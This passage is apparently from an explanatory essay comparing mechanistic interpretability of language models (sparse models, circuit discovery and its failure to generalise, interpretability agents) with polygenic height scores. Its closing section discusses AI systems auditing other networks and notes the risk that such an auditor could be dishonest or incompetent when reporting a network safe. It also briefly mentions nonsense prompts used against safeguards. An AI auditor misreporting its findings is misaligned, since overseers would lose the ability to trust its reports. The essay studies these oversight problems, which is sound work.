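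*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports attempts to explain individual weights. These succeeded for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in an ordinary model. Even so, a model with millions of nonzero weights has too many for a person to read one by one.

Geneticists have no comparable option for human traits, because they can't raise a population of people whose height has a simple explanation. They can simplify laboratory organisms, but even the cell with 473 genes was hard to explain. Unlike the cell's builders, Gao and colleagues limited the number of connections and let the number of neurons grow, so each neuron had fewer influences to explain. This suggests that the number of parts matters less for explanation than how densely they are connected.

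In a preliminary experiment to connect sparse models with ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. Explaining one of the most capable models this way across all its training text would take too much computation, so they suggest concentrating on a few important behaviours, such as deception.

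### Any prompt, but not every prompt

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible prompts of ten fragments. A researcher can try any one of them, but trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10³³ years. Most of these prompts are nonsense, but people sometimes use nonsense to try to get around a model's safeguards.

If an explanation correctly predicts the model's behaviour on a million randomly chosen prompts, the researcher can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three in a million prompts of the same kind. The test doesn't measure how often the explanation fails on other kinds of prompts, which the researcher has to cover by reasoning from the mechanism.

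That reasoning often fails for circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four commonly used tasks. In one task, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to output what a particular box contains. For each version, the researchers found a circuit made up of 5% of the model's connections and tested it on the other versions. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the whole model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every part patched from a different prompt.

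In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other version's prompts as the circuit found for those prompts. In 86 pairs only one circuit did, and in 7 neither did. The model apparently did not always perform the task in the same way across versions, although a person would say the task was the same.

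A single circuit can also score well when it combines separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box questions and searched Llama-3.1-8B for one circuit that handled both. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, whereas the circuit they had found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit was largely a combination of two mechanisms. Of its connections, 15% were found only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. Rai and colleagues recommend first sorting prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. This makes the explanation more accurate but also longer, because there are several circuits to describe.

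Such scores may not even identify the best of several circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which an automatic method had found a better circuit, but a worse one did better on the usual score. In one set of these cases, choosing by this score lowered performance on new inputs by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

Some circuits do generalise. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a circuit that models use to find answers in a text they are given. The researchers identified the circuit with one set of questions, then removed it and tested the models on questions from three other collections. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed random connections. This shows that the circuit matters for the new questions, but not that it is all a model needs to answer them.

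Polygenic scores have a similar problem with new populations. Yengo and colleagues found that the 12,111 height variants predict about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only about 10% to 20% among people of other ancestries. One reason is that variants differ in frequency. A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variance, so one with a frequency of 50% in one population and 5% in another contributes about five times as much variance in the first, even if its effect is the same in both. Another reason is that linkage disequilibrium differs, so a variant that is correlated with a nearby causal variant in one population may be less correlated with it in another.

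Genetic effects appear similar across ancestries, so a polygenic score can fail even where the biology is the same. A circuit that fails on a new version of a task may indicate that the model uses a different mechanism there. Researchers can check this within hours by searching for another circuit, while geneticists have to recruit and measure a large new group of people. Full access to the model therefore makes it much easier to repair an explanation once it is known to fail, but it doesn't let researchers identify in advance the prompts on which the explanation will fail.

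### Explanations that only machines can read

Length may matter less if the reader is another AI system. At one second per feature, one copy could go through the 30 million features of Claude's transcoder in about a year, and 1,000 copies could do so in under nine hours. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that features may someday only need to be interpretable to AI. Gao and colleagues think that automated readers may be necessary for complicated behaviours, and that simpler circuits would give these readers better material.

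AI agents already do much of the work of an interpretability researcher. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that chooses features to study, proposes explanations and refines them through repeated tests. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for the harder job of explaining what each part of a circuit does and how the parts work together.

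So far, access to a network's internals has not given these agents a clear advantage. An agent can also explain a model by observing only its behaviour, and such explanations are useful if they predict what the model will do on new inputs. Barez and colleagues report that agents did not clearly improve when given activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Better tools might change this, but for now the result is evidence against the idea that the limits of human reading are the only obstacle to getting a useful explanation from full access.

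Judging the agents' explanations is also difficult. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gave agents a task and a circuit to explain. Their explanations seemed to agree with those of human experts, but the comparison had problems. Two good explanations can differ in wording or level of detail, and the same agent can give different answers in different runs. An agent may also have read the published explanation during training, in which case agreement shows only that it remembers what it read. The paper proposes checking instead whether parts of the network can replace one another as their descriptions imply, which requires no human judgement.

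Human labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues generally found them more reliable than automatic ones, but they at first thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. They noticed the mistake only because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum. They expect such mistakes to be much worse for the dozens of slightly different features involved in refusing a request, where nobody can list all the cases.

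The main objection to machine readers is that if an AI system studies millions of features and reports that a network is safe, people have to trust the competence and honesty of that system rather than the network. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability "ultimately a human project" because its methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them.

Geneticists trust a polygenic score without reading its thousands of effects because it predicts the heights of people who were not in the original study. People could test an AI reader in the same way, by checking its predictions, much as Gao and colleagues checked theirs with long lists of brackets. This works well when the reader predicts that the network will fail on a particular input. But if it predicts that no input will ever make the network behave dangerously, there is no particular prompt to test. People can sample some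 of the 10⁵⁰ possibilities or use a second AI system to check the first, but then they have to decide whether to trust the second one.
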